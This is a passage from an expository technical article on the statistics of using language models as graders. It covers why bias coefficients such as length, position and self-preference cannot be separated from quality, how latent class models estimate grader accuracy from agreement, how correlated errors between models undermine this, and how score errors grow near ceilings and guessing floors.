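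*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) gives the exact condition under which comparisons determine the position effect, κ, assuming it is the same for every pair. If the comparisons link all the answers, showing a pair in both orders satisfies this condition. So does showing A before B, B before C, and C before A, because adding the three log-odds cancels the quality gaps and leaves 3κ.

The condition also fails if every new system is compared with the same baseline and its answer always appears first. Position is then a fixed attribute of each system, like length, and a grader's preference for the first answer is indistinguishable from a weak baseline. AlpacaEval avoids this by randomising the order of the answers.

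### How a prior settles the split

A Bayesian analysis will still produce a single estimate of c. Xu and colleagues use bell-shaped priors centred on zero, one for each quality and one for c. The choice between the three columns of the table depends only on these priors. The prior on quality gives more weight to columns whose qualities are close together. The squared distances of the three qualities from their average add up to 2 in the first and last columns, but only 0.5 in the middle column. The fit will therefore tend towards the middle column, unless the prior on c pulls c strongly towards zero.

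Let φ be the apparent quality, N the number of answers, λ the tightness of the prior on quality and τ the standard deviation of the prior on c. Once the comparisons have determined φ, the most probable coefficient is

**estimated c = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + 1/τ²)**

Var(x) is the variance of the attribute across answers. Cov(φ, x) is its covariance with apparent quality, which is positive if elaborate answers do better. When the prior on c is loose, 1/τ² is close to zero and the formula reduces to Cov(φ, x)/Var(x), the slope of a line fitted to apparent quality against the attribute. In the example, the two elaborate answers have an average apparent quality of 1.5 and the terse one has 0. The estimate of c is therefore 1.5, and the model treats the whole difference as bias.

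The choice of prior can change the ranking even when the verdicts are the same. With λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, the main settings that Xu and colleagues use, the estimate of c is 1.3 and B is 0.3 units worse than C. With 1/τ² = 1, the estimate is 0.6 and B is 0.4 units better than C.

Using the formula means assuming that true quality is unrelated to length, and the estimate is right when that assumption holds. It would hold if an evaluator added empty elaboration to answers at random. It is less plausible for medical advice, where an answer may be longer because it covers the side effects. If elaborate answers are one unit better on average, the estimate of c under a loose prior will be one unit too high, and the correction will remove one unit of real quality.

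Correcting can still be better than doing nothing. With a loose prior, the correction leaves an error in the comparison between elaborate and terse answers equal to the real difference in quality, instead of an error equal to the bias. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on how biased the grader was and the number of answers.

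Statisticians who rank competitors using both results and attributes have made different assumptions. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, require each competitor's "intrinsic score" to be uncorrelated with the attributes, which gives the same split as a very loose prior on c. They define the intrinsic score as whatever the attributes do not explain, so the requirement becomes a claim about the grader only if someone calls that remainder true quality. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) instead assumes that only a few competitors have an intrinsic score and that the attributes fully explain the scores of the rest.

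Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues put a weak penalty on AlpacaEval's length coefficient so that the regression attributes poor results to the system before attributing them to answer length. Otherwise, a developer could truncate the answers that a system was likely to get wrong, and the length correction would attribute the losses to length.

### Why more data and better tuning do not help

More comparisons give a more precise estimate of apparent quality, but the three columns of the table still fit equally well. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real graders, where 26 times as many comparisons provided no evidence about c. In the three-answer example, with λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate of c never falls below about 1.1, however often the grader repeats its verdicts.

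Adding more answers can mislead because it makes the estimate look more certain. If the priors stay the same and half of the answers are elaborate, the standard deviation falls to 0.36 for 30 answers and 0.12 for 300. This precision comes from the prior, which treats each answer's quality as independent of its length. Under that assumption, any link between quality and length in a small sample is a coincidence that will fade as the sample grows. If longer answers really are better, the link won't fade, and the analyst will become increasingly confident in the wrong value of c.

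Some analysts choose τ by finding the prior under which the observed verdicts are most probable, but this cannot separate grader bias from quality. A strong relationship between apparent quality and length favours a loose prior on c whether the grader is biased or longer answers are better. Testing the model on verdicts held back from the fit does not help either, because all the explanations predict the same verdicts. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that the penalties fitting programs often add guarantee a finite estimate, but that when several explanations predict the same verdicts, the penalty determines which one the program returns.

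To separate quality from bias, an evaluator needs a different kind of data, such as trusted labels or pairs of responses with the same content at different lengths. The responses in each pair have the same quality but different values of x.

### Earlier versions of the result

Xu and colleagues claim "no theorem that would surprise a psychometrician". Economists know the same problem from panel data, which follow the same people over several years. If a model gives each worker a baseline wage, economists can estimate how wages change when someone joins a union, but not how birthplace affects them. A worker's birthplace never changes, so its effect is part of the baseline.

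The usual remedy is to compare each person or item with itself under different conditions. Xu and colleagues trace this approach to Andersen's 1970 work on the Rasch model and Chamberlain's 1980 work on panel data. They also cite a related problem that Neyman and Scott described in 1948. When each new unit of data adds a new unknown, the estimate of a quantity common to all units can converge to the wrong value. The problem with c is different because the likelihood is the same for every value of c.

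Psychometricians have studied similar questions about test items that seem to favour one group of candidates and about raters, as Eckes did with the gender gap in the German writing test. Xu and colleagues present the application to language-model graders as new. They argue that researchers in that field have been reporting bias coefficients as though the comparisons had measured them.

### Self-preference

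The proof applies to graders that may favour their own model family. Let x be 1 for systems from the grader's family and 0 for the rest. Each system's x is fixed because its family does not change between questions. If a grader prefers a system from its own family to one from another family 73% of the time, that system may be one unit better, or the two may be equally good and the grader biased by one unit. With only one grader, the comparisons fit both explanations equally well.

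Katoch and colleagues report a same-family coefficient of 0.411 for GPT-4 as a grader on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. A bias of that size would give models in GPT-4's family 60% of the wins against equally good models from other families. The paper gives confidence intervals for the position and length terms but not for this one. If GPT-4 was the only grader, its paired verdicts cannot have determined the coefficient. The value must then depend on the penalty in the fit, or on how the statistical model uses the scores GPT-4 gave to single answers.

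A second grader provides some information. Suppose grader 1 and system 1 belong to one family, and grader 2 and system 2 to another. Grader 1 prefers system 1 in 73% of comparisons (log-odds of 1), and grader 2 prefers it in 50% (log-odds of 0). These results have many possible explanations.

| System 1's real lead | Grader 1's bias towards its own family | Grader 2's bias towards its own family |
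|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

As with marks, the comparisons determine only how much more grader 1 favours system 1 than grader 2 does, so the two biases always add up to 1. We get the first row if we assume that grader 2 is neutral, and the last if we assume that grader 1 is.

Agreement between the graders does not show that they are unbiased. In an example from Liu and colleagues, both graders choose each system half the time. The systems may be equally good and the graders fair. But the results would be the same if system 1 were one unit better, grader 1 were biased against its own family by one unit, and grader 2 were biased towards its own by the same amount. Both graders would then underrate system 1 equally, and a fair grader would choose it in 73% of comparisons.

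Liu and colleagues prove that the ambiguity remains with any number of systems and graders, as long as they all come from the same two families. Raising the quality of every system in one family and adjusting each grader's bias to compensate leaves all the predictions unchanged. Rankings within each family are unaffected.

In their model, a grader from a third family resolves the ambiguity. If it prefers system 1 with log-odds of 0.5, then system 1's real lead is 0.5 and the middle row of the table is correct. The model has no family term for a grader whose family is not competing, so it treats the third grader as neutral. But if that grader leans towards system 2 by 0.5, the last row is correct. This is quite possible, since Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that graders favour systems that behave like themselves, even outside their own family.

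With three families that each supply a grader and a system, each grader can serve as the outsider for the other two families' systems. If all three graders are equally sensitive to quality, system 1's lead over system 2 as measured by grader 3, plus system 2's lead over system 3 as measured by grader 1, should equal system 1's lead over system 3 as measured by grader 2. A mismatch would show that at least one grader is not neutral between the other two families, but a match would not prove that all three are neutral, because the equality would still hold if, for instance, they all overrated system 1 by the same amount.

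Other researchers look for a reference outside the panel of graders. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores that a model gives its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' actual quality. The measured bias is only as accurate as these judgments. The comparison with equally poor answers in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also requires assuming that the grader is not biased for or against the model that wrote those answers.

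## Using several graders when there is no answer key

Gold judgments are expensive, and many tasks have none. Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test for a disease that no existing test detects perfectly. They can estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from their results alone, provided the tests make their mistakes independently. Evaluators can estimate the accuracy of a panel of graders the same way, but they need to know how often the graders agree about particular answers, which overall pass rates do not show.

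### What agreement reveals about accuracy

A latent class model assumes that every answer belongs to one of two hidden classes, correct or incorrect, and that every grader has an unknown sensitivity q1 and specificity q0. Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes it as a way to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, from several unreliable labels per item. Hui and Walter's 1980 model for medical tests assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a patient has the disease, one test's result gives no further information about another's (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025, *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*).

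For graders, conditional independence means that we can multiply their pass rates within each class. If a, b and c are three graders, the share of answers that all of them pass is

**π × q1a × q1b × q1c + (1 − π) × (1 − q0a) × (1 − q0b) × (1 − q0c)**

The other patterns of verdicts have similar formulas. Suppose three equally accurate graders each pass 78% of a system's answers. The graders could be perfect and the system's true accuracy 78%. They could have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the system's true accuracy could be 80%. Or they could be passing 78% of answers at random. These explanations predict different patterns of verdicts.

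| Verdicts on an answer | Perfect graders | Imperfect graders | Random graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass it | 78% | 59% | 47% |
| Two pass it | 0% | 23% | 40% |
| One passes it | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| None passes it | 22% | 7% | 1% |

Independent graders agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same truth. To measure this, take the share of answers that two graders both pass and subtract the share we would expect if their verdicts were unrelated. The result is the covariance of their verdicts, and under the model it equals

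**π(1 − π) × Ja × Jb**

where J is Youden's J for each grader. In the middle column, any two graders both pass 66.6% of answers, against 60.8% for unrelated verdicts. The difference of 5.8 points is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6.

Three graders give three covariances, one for each pair. Multiplying the two that involve grader a and dividing by the third gives π(1 − π) × Ja². So if one grader agrees with each of the others more than they agree with each other, that grader must be the most accurate of the three. The share of answers that all three pass is then the last quantity needed to separate π from J.

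Dawid and Skene fitted their model with the EM algorithm, which alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the error rates. An analyst might start by labeling each answer with the majority verdict, then use those labels to estimate π and each grader's error rates. The analyst uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, uses those probabilities to update the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. With the error rates in the middle column, an answer that two of the three graders pass has an 84% chance of being correct, and an answer that only one passes has a 20% chance.

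### Counting equations and unknowns

Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts on an answer. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: π, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two graders give three independent shares for five unknowns, so many different sets of values fit equally well.

Hui and Walter's design makes up the shortfall by adding a second population, here a second system marked by the same two graders. The second system adds three independent shares but only one unknown, its own true accuracy, which brings the totals to six shares and six unknowns. With a single grader, each new system adds one pass rate and one unknown accuracy, so the evaluator is always two equations short.

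Here is an example with two graders and two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 78% | 54% |
| Grader 2 passes | 66% | 38% |
| Both pass | 58.2% | 30.6% |

Let Δ be the difference between the systems' true accuracies. Each grader multiplies this difference by its J, according to the score equation, so J1 × Δ is 0.24 and J2 × Δ is 0.28. Their product, J1 × J2 × Δ², is 0.0672. For system A, the covariance is 0.582 − 0.78 × 0.66, which is also 0.0672. Since the covariance equals π(1 − π) × J1 × J2, system A's π(1 − π) must equal Δ². For system B, the covariance is 0.1008, so its π(1 − π) must equal 1.5 × Δ². True accuracies of 80% for A and 40% for B satisfy both conditions. The graders' J values are then 0.6 and 0.7, and their sensitivities and specificities follow from the pass rates.

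*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested this design on a small scale, using two classifiers that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant in two groups of tumours, and compared the estimates with the truth. For one classifier, the estimated error rates of 0.101 and 0.453 were close to the actual rates of 0.132 and 0.451. The estimated shares of malignant tumours were much less accurate, at 82% instead of 64% in one group and 4% instead of 12% in the other. In a benchmark, errors like these would exaggerate the gap between two systems. Both classifiers were trained on the same data, so they may well have shared errors.

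With two graders and only one system, a weaker assumption can still bound the difference in the graders' sensitivity. *Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test* (2010) studies pairs of medical tests in which one is known to be no more specific than the other. Suppose grader 1 passes 60% of answers and grader 2 passes 70%, and grader 1 is no better at rejecting wrong answers. Grader 1 then passes at least as many wrong answers as grader 2, so it must pass fewer correct ones. Its sensitivity must be at least 10 percentage points lower than grader 2's, even if the graders' errors are not independent.

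### When the counts are not enough

Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a single solution. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (Ouyang and Xu, 2021) reviews earlier results on this question. Gyllenberg and colleagues showed in 1994 that latent class models for yes-or-no responses are not strictly identifiable, meaning that some parameter values cannot be recovered. Allman, Matias and Rhodes gave conditions in 2009 for generic identifiability, under which these exceptions make up a negligible part of the possible values. Values close to an exception are nearly as much of a problem for evaluators as the exception itself.

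The two-system design does not work when the systems are equally accurate, because both produce the same three shares and the second system adds no information. If two systems' true accuracies differ by two points, the expected difference in their pass rates under a grader with J = 0.6 is 1.2 points. With 1,000 answers from each system and pass rates near 78%, the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so the evaluator may not be able to tell which system is better.

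The design also assumes that each grader has the same error rates on both systems. If the rates can differ, there are ten unknowns and still only six equations. Using three graders on a single system removes the need for this assumption, but their errors must still be independent.

Every solution also has a mirror image in which "correct" and "incorrect" are swapped. In the worked example, true accuracies of 20% for A and 60% for B fit the six shares just as well as 80% and 40% do, but they imply that every grader is worse than chance. Evaluators normally rule out the mirror image by assuming that the graders are better than chance.

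Specificity is almost impossible to estimate when a system gets nearly everything right, because only wrong answers provide information about it. Suppose three graders with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 mark 1,000 answers from a system with a true accuracy of 98%. Only 20 answers are wrong. Even an evaluator who knew which 20 could measure a grader's specificity only to within about 20 percentage points either way. An evaluator who doesn't know sees each grader reject about 112 answers, 98 of which are correct. Unanimous rejections are more informative, but we would expect about eight of them if specificity is 0.7 and about five if it is 0.6, a difference that chance can easily produce. At a true accuracy of 100%, there are no wrong answers, so specificity can't be estimated at all. An evaluator who needs to know how a grader treats wrong answers must therefore include weaker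 systems.

The three-grader design on one system also leaves no equations to test the model, because estimation uses all seven. A fourth grader provides 15 equations for nine unknowns, and the extra equations can reveal some kinds of misfit.

### Rankings from each grader's totals

Many leaderboards publish each grader's totals but don't record which answers the graders agreed on. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves what evaluators can learn from such totals if they have unlimited data but no trusted labels.

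For right-or-wrong marking, they place each system on a line from 0% to 100% according to its pass rate. The grader would put a system whose answers were all wrong at 1 − q0 and one whose answers were all right at q1. Every real system lies between these two points, and its true accuracy is the fraction of the way it lies from the first to the second.

Suppose the grader passes 78% of system A's answers and 54% of system B's. If it passes 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, the true accuracies are 80% for A and 40% for B. If it passes 50% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones, they are 93% and 13%. The grader's error rates change the accuracies but not their order, so one grader is enough to rank the systems, as long as it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system.

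Vossler and colleagues also allow for graders that score their own answers differently from other systems' answers. The ranking is still identifiable if there are at least two graders and four systems, two of which are not graders. Each grader's scores for these two outsiders provide a scale for placing the other grader, so the ranking doesn't depend on how graders score themselves. Suppose grader 2 passes 50% of outsider 3's answers, 70% of outsider 4's and 60% of grader 1's. Grader 1's true accuracy is halfway between the outsiders'. If grader 1 passes 40% of outsider 3's answers, 80% of outsider 4's and 70% of grader 2's, then grader 2's true accuracy is three-quarters of the way from outsider 3's to outsider 4's. The order from worst to best is therefore outsider 3, grader 1, grader 2, outsider 4.

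If error rates vary more freely, the grader is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly, whatever their true accuracies, only when it doesn't favour the weaker one. It must pass the better system's correct answers at least as often as the weaker system's, and the same applies to their wrong answers.

### Rankings with three or more marks

With marks of 1, 2 and 3, the line becomes a triangle. Its corners represent systems that receive only 1s, only 2s or only 3s, and every other system is a point whose position depends on its mix of marks. The grader's errors define a smaller triangle inside it, where each corner is the mix of marks the grader gives to answers that deserve a particular mark.

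The share of a system's answers that deserve a 1 depends on the system's distance from the side of the triangle joining the other two corners. An analyst who does not know the grader's error rates can tilt that side while keeping every system inside the triangle, and this can change which of two systems is farther from it. Right-or-wrong marking does not have this problem because it places the systems on a line, which has no side to tilt.

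If we raise the corners of the smaller triangle to heights of 1, 2 and 3 and stretch a flat sheet between them, a system's true average mark is the height of the sheet above its point. Moving the corners changes the slope of the sheet, which can change which system has the highest average.

The following table shows a reversal. One explanation is that the grader makes no mistakes. The other is that it gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3 and grades everything else correctly.

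| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s, 2s and 3s that the grader gave | 10%, 80%, 10% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| True average if the grader is perfect | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| True shares if the grader misses half of the 3s | 10%, 70%, 20% | 40%, 0%, 60% |
| True average if the grader misses half of the 3s | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Both explanations apply the same error rates to both systems and fit the totals exactly. Vossler and colleagues prove that such pairs of systems exist for any scale with three or more marks, however many graders contribute totals. They offer this as a formal basis for the "folk wisdom" that language models are better at two-level marking. Some rankings on longer scales are still safe in practice. If one system gets mostly 3s and another mostly 1s, only a grader with very unusual errors could have reversed their order.

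### Totals and patterns

These theorems are consistent with Hui and Walter's design, which recovers true accuracy as well as rankings, because the design uses the joint pattern of verdicts on each answer and the theorems use only each grader's totals. In the two-system example, the totals are the four pass rates. Without the shares of answers that both graders passed, there are only four equations for six unknowns.

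Grading more systems does not solve this, even when there are more pass rates than unknowns. Two graders marking 19 systems, for example, produce 38 pass rates with only 23 unknowns. But each grader's pass rates are a straight-line function of the same true accuracies, so an analyst can stretch or shift all the accuracies and still match every pass rate by changing the graders' error rates.

Joint patterns can also help with longer scales. Three graders using three marks can produce 27 patterns, which give 26 independent shares. There are 20 unknowns: two true shares and six error rates for each grader. Joint patterns from three independent graders can therefore generally identify a ranking that their totals alone cannot. Vossler and colleagues write that no averaging or ensemble method can overcome the limits they prove. This is true of methods that use only totals, but a latent class model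 can do better if its independence assumption holds.

### A Bayesian method for uncertain rankings

Vossler and colleagues also developed a Bayesian method that gives each system a range of plausible ranks. It includes several graders but treats their marks as if each had graded a separate sample of answers, so it doesn't use their agreement on individual answers. Its priors reflect the beliefs that graders usually give marks close to the deserved one and behave fairly similarly across systems. Vossler and colleagues recommend varying the strength of both priors. If the ranking changes, the evaluator needs better prior information or some trusted labels.

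They tested the method on five benchmarks that had answer keys, human scores or reference solutions. Nineteen systems answered the questions in GPQA, MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH, which test science, professional knowledge and competition mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, chosen because they were imperfect, graded the answers without seeing the key. The other two benchmarks were SummEval, which covers summaries, and MTBench, which covers conversations.

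Rankings on GPQA, SummEval and MTBench hardly changed when the analysts relaxed the assumption that graders treat all systems alike, with correlations above 0.95 between the old and new rankings. When they relaxed it the most, the correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU Pro. MMLU Pro uses right-or-wrong scoring, so its ranking would be identifiable if the assumption held, but the drop shows that the ranking is sensitive to that assumption.

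The table compares the method with a baseline that averages the graders' marks and obtains intervals by resampling the questions (the bootstrap). Coverage is the share of systems whose 95% interval contains their true rank.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, Bayesian | Rank correlation, bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian | Coverage, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.916 | 0.922 | 89% | 56% |
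| MMLU Pro | 0.940 | 0.884 | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.791 | 0.767 | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval | 0.888 | 0.885 | 92% | 73% |
| MTBench | 1.000 | 0.943 | 100% | 100% |

Coverage improves greatly because the intervals are wider, but it is still well below 95% on Omni-MATH. The ranking improves less. The paper claims higher correlations on every benchmark, but the simple average did slightly better on GPQA, and a Bradley-Terry model did better on SummEval, with a correlation of 0.902. The difference on MTBench is the same as swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking of six would produce. The "true" ranking on Omni-MATH came from the same language-model graders after they had seen reference solutions, so it may contain some of their biases.

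In another test on GPQA, the experimenters raised each grader's marks for systems from its own family 80% of the time. The Bayesian method, which can exclude these marks, had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking and 85% coverage, compared with 0.68 and 6% for simple averaging.

The results depend on the form of the prior. Changing the assumed quality of the graders within the chosen form made almost no difference, but two other forms were unstable. With one, the fit to MMLU Pro settled on a mirror-image solution, in which a grader passed 84% of wrong answers and 63% of correct ones. The estimated ranking was nearly the reverse of the true one (correlation −0.89). The chosen form avoids this by requiring graders to give higher marks to better answers.

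### How shared errors pass for accuracy

Three copies of the same grader agree on every answer. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the system's true accuracy is 80%, all three pass the same 78% of the answers and reject the other 22%. Perfect graders would produce this pattern in the first table, so a latent class model would estimate that the graders never make mistakes.

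Errors that graders only partly share are harder to notice. Suppose 60% of system A's answers are correct, 20% are wrong but plausible, and 20% are obviously wrong. Each grader passes 90% of the correct answers, 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the obviously wrong ones. Within each group, the graders err independently. Their real specificity is 50%, because they pass most of the plausible wrong answers.

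The verdicts do not distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones, so the latent class model groups them together. It estimates a true accuracy of 80% and a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and these values fit every pattern of verdicts exactly. Adding graders with the same weakness would not help, because the extra equations would also fit.

Now suppose system B gets 70% correct, with 5% plausible errors and 25% obvious ones. The model estimates B's accuracy at 75% and A's at 80%, although B is actually ten points more accurate. The graders' overall pass rates also put the systems in the wrong order, at 74% for A and 70% for B. This does not contradict the theorem about rankings, because the graders' error rates differ between the two systems, with a specificity of 50% on A and 77% on B.

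Shared errors also distort the results when one grader is checked against another, as is commonly done. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives the size of the distortion for medical tests. If errors are independent, using an imperfect reference makes a useful test look worse than it is. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, checked against an equally good one on a system with a true accuracy of 80%, appears to have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.48. Errors that tend to coincide push both estimates up instead, to 1 if the graders are identical. Subtil and colleagues note that such errors are likely when tests work in similar ways or when some cases are harder than others for every test.

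### Do language models share errors?

Language models often make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from HELM, a collection of benchmark results. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. Using graders from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. More capable graders may not help either, since the more accurate models had more correlated errors.

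*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

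Both studies tested models on answering questions, which is a different task from grading. But a grader without an answer key may have to solve the problem to judge the answer. If several graders make the same mistake in solving it, they will accept the same wrong answer and reject the right one.

Ba and colleagues provided more direct evidence by comparing the majority verdicts of language-model panels with trusted labels on five benchmarks. They also tested whether a Dawid-Skene model could identify which verdicts to trust. The last column of the table shows how often the majority was wrong on the half of the items with the lowest Dawid-Skene uncertainty.

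| Benchmark | Graders | Majority wrong, all items | Majority wrong, least uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 22% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 12% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 9% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 27% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 20% |

If 17 graders were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be wrong on only about 4% of items. On MMLU, the majority was wrong on 23%. Independent graders would produce that rate if each were right only about 59% of the time. Shared errors are a more likely explanation, though the majority's error rate does not measure them directly. On Chatbot Arena, some of the apparent errors may come from inconsistent human preferences.

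The Dawid-Skene model's confidence was informative on most benchmarks, but many of the verdicts with the highest confidence were still wrong. Ba and colleagues got fewer errors with a score that also measures how far each grader departs from the rest of the panel and, where possible, whether verdicts change when the answers are reordered or the instructions vary. In the half of items that this score rated safest, the majority verdict was wrong on 6% for MMLU and 20% for Chatbot Arena. The score can identify unstable verdicts without labels, but it will still rate a verdict as safe when every grader consistently makes the same error.

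Statisticians have also tried to model the dependence between errors. In simulations of medical tests by Cerullo and colleagues, the model that assumed independence did badly for most kinds of dependent errors. A more flexible model, which estimates a separate correlation for each pair of tests within each class, performed best overall. A simpler model of dependence sometimes did worse than the model that assumed independence. Dependence mattered less when the tests had high sensitivity, because they missed fewer cases.

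These models may need more information than the verdicts provide. With three graders, allowing each pair to have correlated errors, separately for correct and incorrect answers, raises the number of unknowns from seven to 13, but there are still only seven equations. With five graders, there are 31 unknowns and 31 equations. Even so, Subtil and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that models with different forms of dependence can fit the same results equally well but give different estimates of accuracy.

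## Why errors grow when scores are near the ceiling or near chance

Combining several graders can reduce but never eliminate the error in an estimate of true accuracy. Converting that estimate to capability magnifies the remaining error by an amount that depends on the score. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at 50% but can matter more than anything else in the analysis at 99%.

### From score error to capability error

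Start with a perfect grader and items of equal difficulty b. If s is the score, the Rasch model gives

**θ − b = log(s / (1 − s))**

The slope of the right-hand side is 1/s + 1/(1 − s), which simplifies to 1/(s(1 − s)). A small score error δ therefore changes the capability estimate by about

**δ / (s(1 − s))**

One point is worth 0.04 units at 50%, 0.21 units at 95% and about 1.0 unit at 99%. The rule is symmetrical around 50%, so the values at 5% and 1% are the same as those at 95% and 99%.

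The rule works only where the curve is nearly straight over the width of the error. It works at 95%, where losing a point lowers the estimate by 0.19 units and gaining one raises it by 0.23. It fails at 99%, where one point is the whole distance to the ceiling. Dropping to 98% lowers the estimate by 0.70 units, while rising to 100% makes it infinite. Near the ceiling, it is easier to think about the share of wrong answers, because halving it adds about 0.7 units, whether it falls from 2% to 1% or from 1% to 0.5%.

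Errors that cancel out in the average score can still bias the average capability estimate. Suppose a system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 91% on one test and 99% on another. The average score is correct, but the capability estimates are 2.3 and 4.6 in log-odds, which average to 3.5 instead of the correct 2.9.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows how the ceiling can distort a comparison. Eight models answered each of 500 mathematics problems eight times, and each model's most common answer to a problem counted as its final one. Voting added 3.5 percentage points for models that answered without reasoning first and 1.1 points for models that reasoned first. But the reasoning models started at about 95% to 96%, so they had much less room to improve. Both groups closed a quarter of their gap to 100%, a gain of about 0.3 in log-odds.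 Althoubi withdrew the claim that voting helped the models without reasoning three times as much.

### Bias overtakes sampling error

Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from testing a system on a limited number of items. With n independent items, the standard error of the score is √(s(1 − s)/n). Dividing by s(1 − s) converts it to capability:

**standard error of θ = 1 / √(n·s(1 − s))**

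The table compares this with the effect of one percentage point of bias, using the approximate rule.

| Score | Effect of one point of bias | Standard error with 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.45 |

Near the ceiling, bias grows faster than sampling error. The sampling error of the score shrinks from 2.2 points at 50% to 0.4 points at 99%, which offsets part of the stretching. Bias need not shrink, since a grader that rejects 2% of correct answers lowers the score of a system that gets everything right by two points, regardless of the number of items.

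Adding items shrinks the standard error, so a given bias exceeds it over more of the scale. One point of bias exceeds the standard error for scores above about 95% with 500 items, and above about 72% with 2,000. With 2,500 or more, it is at least as large as the standard error at every score.

A perfect score gives only a lower limit on capability. If a system answers all 500 items correctly, we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least 99.4%, which means its capability is at least 5.1 units above the items' difficulty. Its capability could be six units above that difficulty or 20.

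### Guessing floors

Let P be the chance that a system knows the answer to a four-option question, and suppose it guesses at random when it doesn't. The expected score is then

**s = 0.25 + 0.75P**

If P follows the S-curve, a score error δ causes a capability error of 0.75δ / ((s − 0.25)(1 − s)). Here are the two kinds of error again, with the same 500 items.

| Score | Effect of one point of bias | Standard error with 500 items |
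|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 62.5% | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.45 |

One point of bias distorts a score equally at 26% and at 99%, but sampling error is more than four times as large at 26%. Luck has little effect on a system that scores 99%, because it gets nearly every item right. A system that scores 26% is guessing on almost every item, so its score varies by about two points from luck alone. An evaluator would need almost 10,000 items to make the standard error at 26% as small as it is at 99%.

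Some guessers will also score below 25%, which is lower than the expected score at any level of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the Epoch Capabilities Index rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. A raw score of 26% becomes 1.3%. This aligns the bottom of the curve with chance performance but does not remove the random variation caused by guessing.

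The index's noise formula may understate that luck. Epoch AI assumes that the noise in a benchmark's scores is greatest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. If the standard deviation is 10 points at 50%, a typical value under Epoch AI's prior, it is only 2.3 points at 1.3%. But on a test with 198 four-option questions, guessing alone would produce about 4.2 points of noise after rescaling. Near-chance scores on such a test would then appear more precise in the index than they are.

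The floor may be uncertain. A system that refuses to answer some questions can have a floor below 25%, and one that can rule out an implausible option can have a higher floor. For a score s and a floor g, the log-odds of knowing the answer are log((s − g)/(1 − s)). At a score of 30%, they are −1.9 if the floor is 20%, −2.6 if it is 25% and −4.2 if it is 29%.

### Floors and ceilings set by the grader

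A guessing floor of 25% has the same effect as a grader with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.75. Other graders create their own floor at 1 − q0 and ceiling at q1. By the score equation, p = Jπ + (1 − q0), the slope of the score in capability is

**Jπ(1 − π)**

so a score error δ becomes δ / (Jπ(1 − π)). The earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, gives scores between 30% and 90% on average. The table gives the standard error of capability with 500 items, assuming that the evaluator knows q1 and q0 exactly.

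| True accuracy | Expected score | Standard error, perfect grader | Standard error, this grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.6% | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
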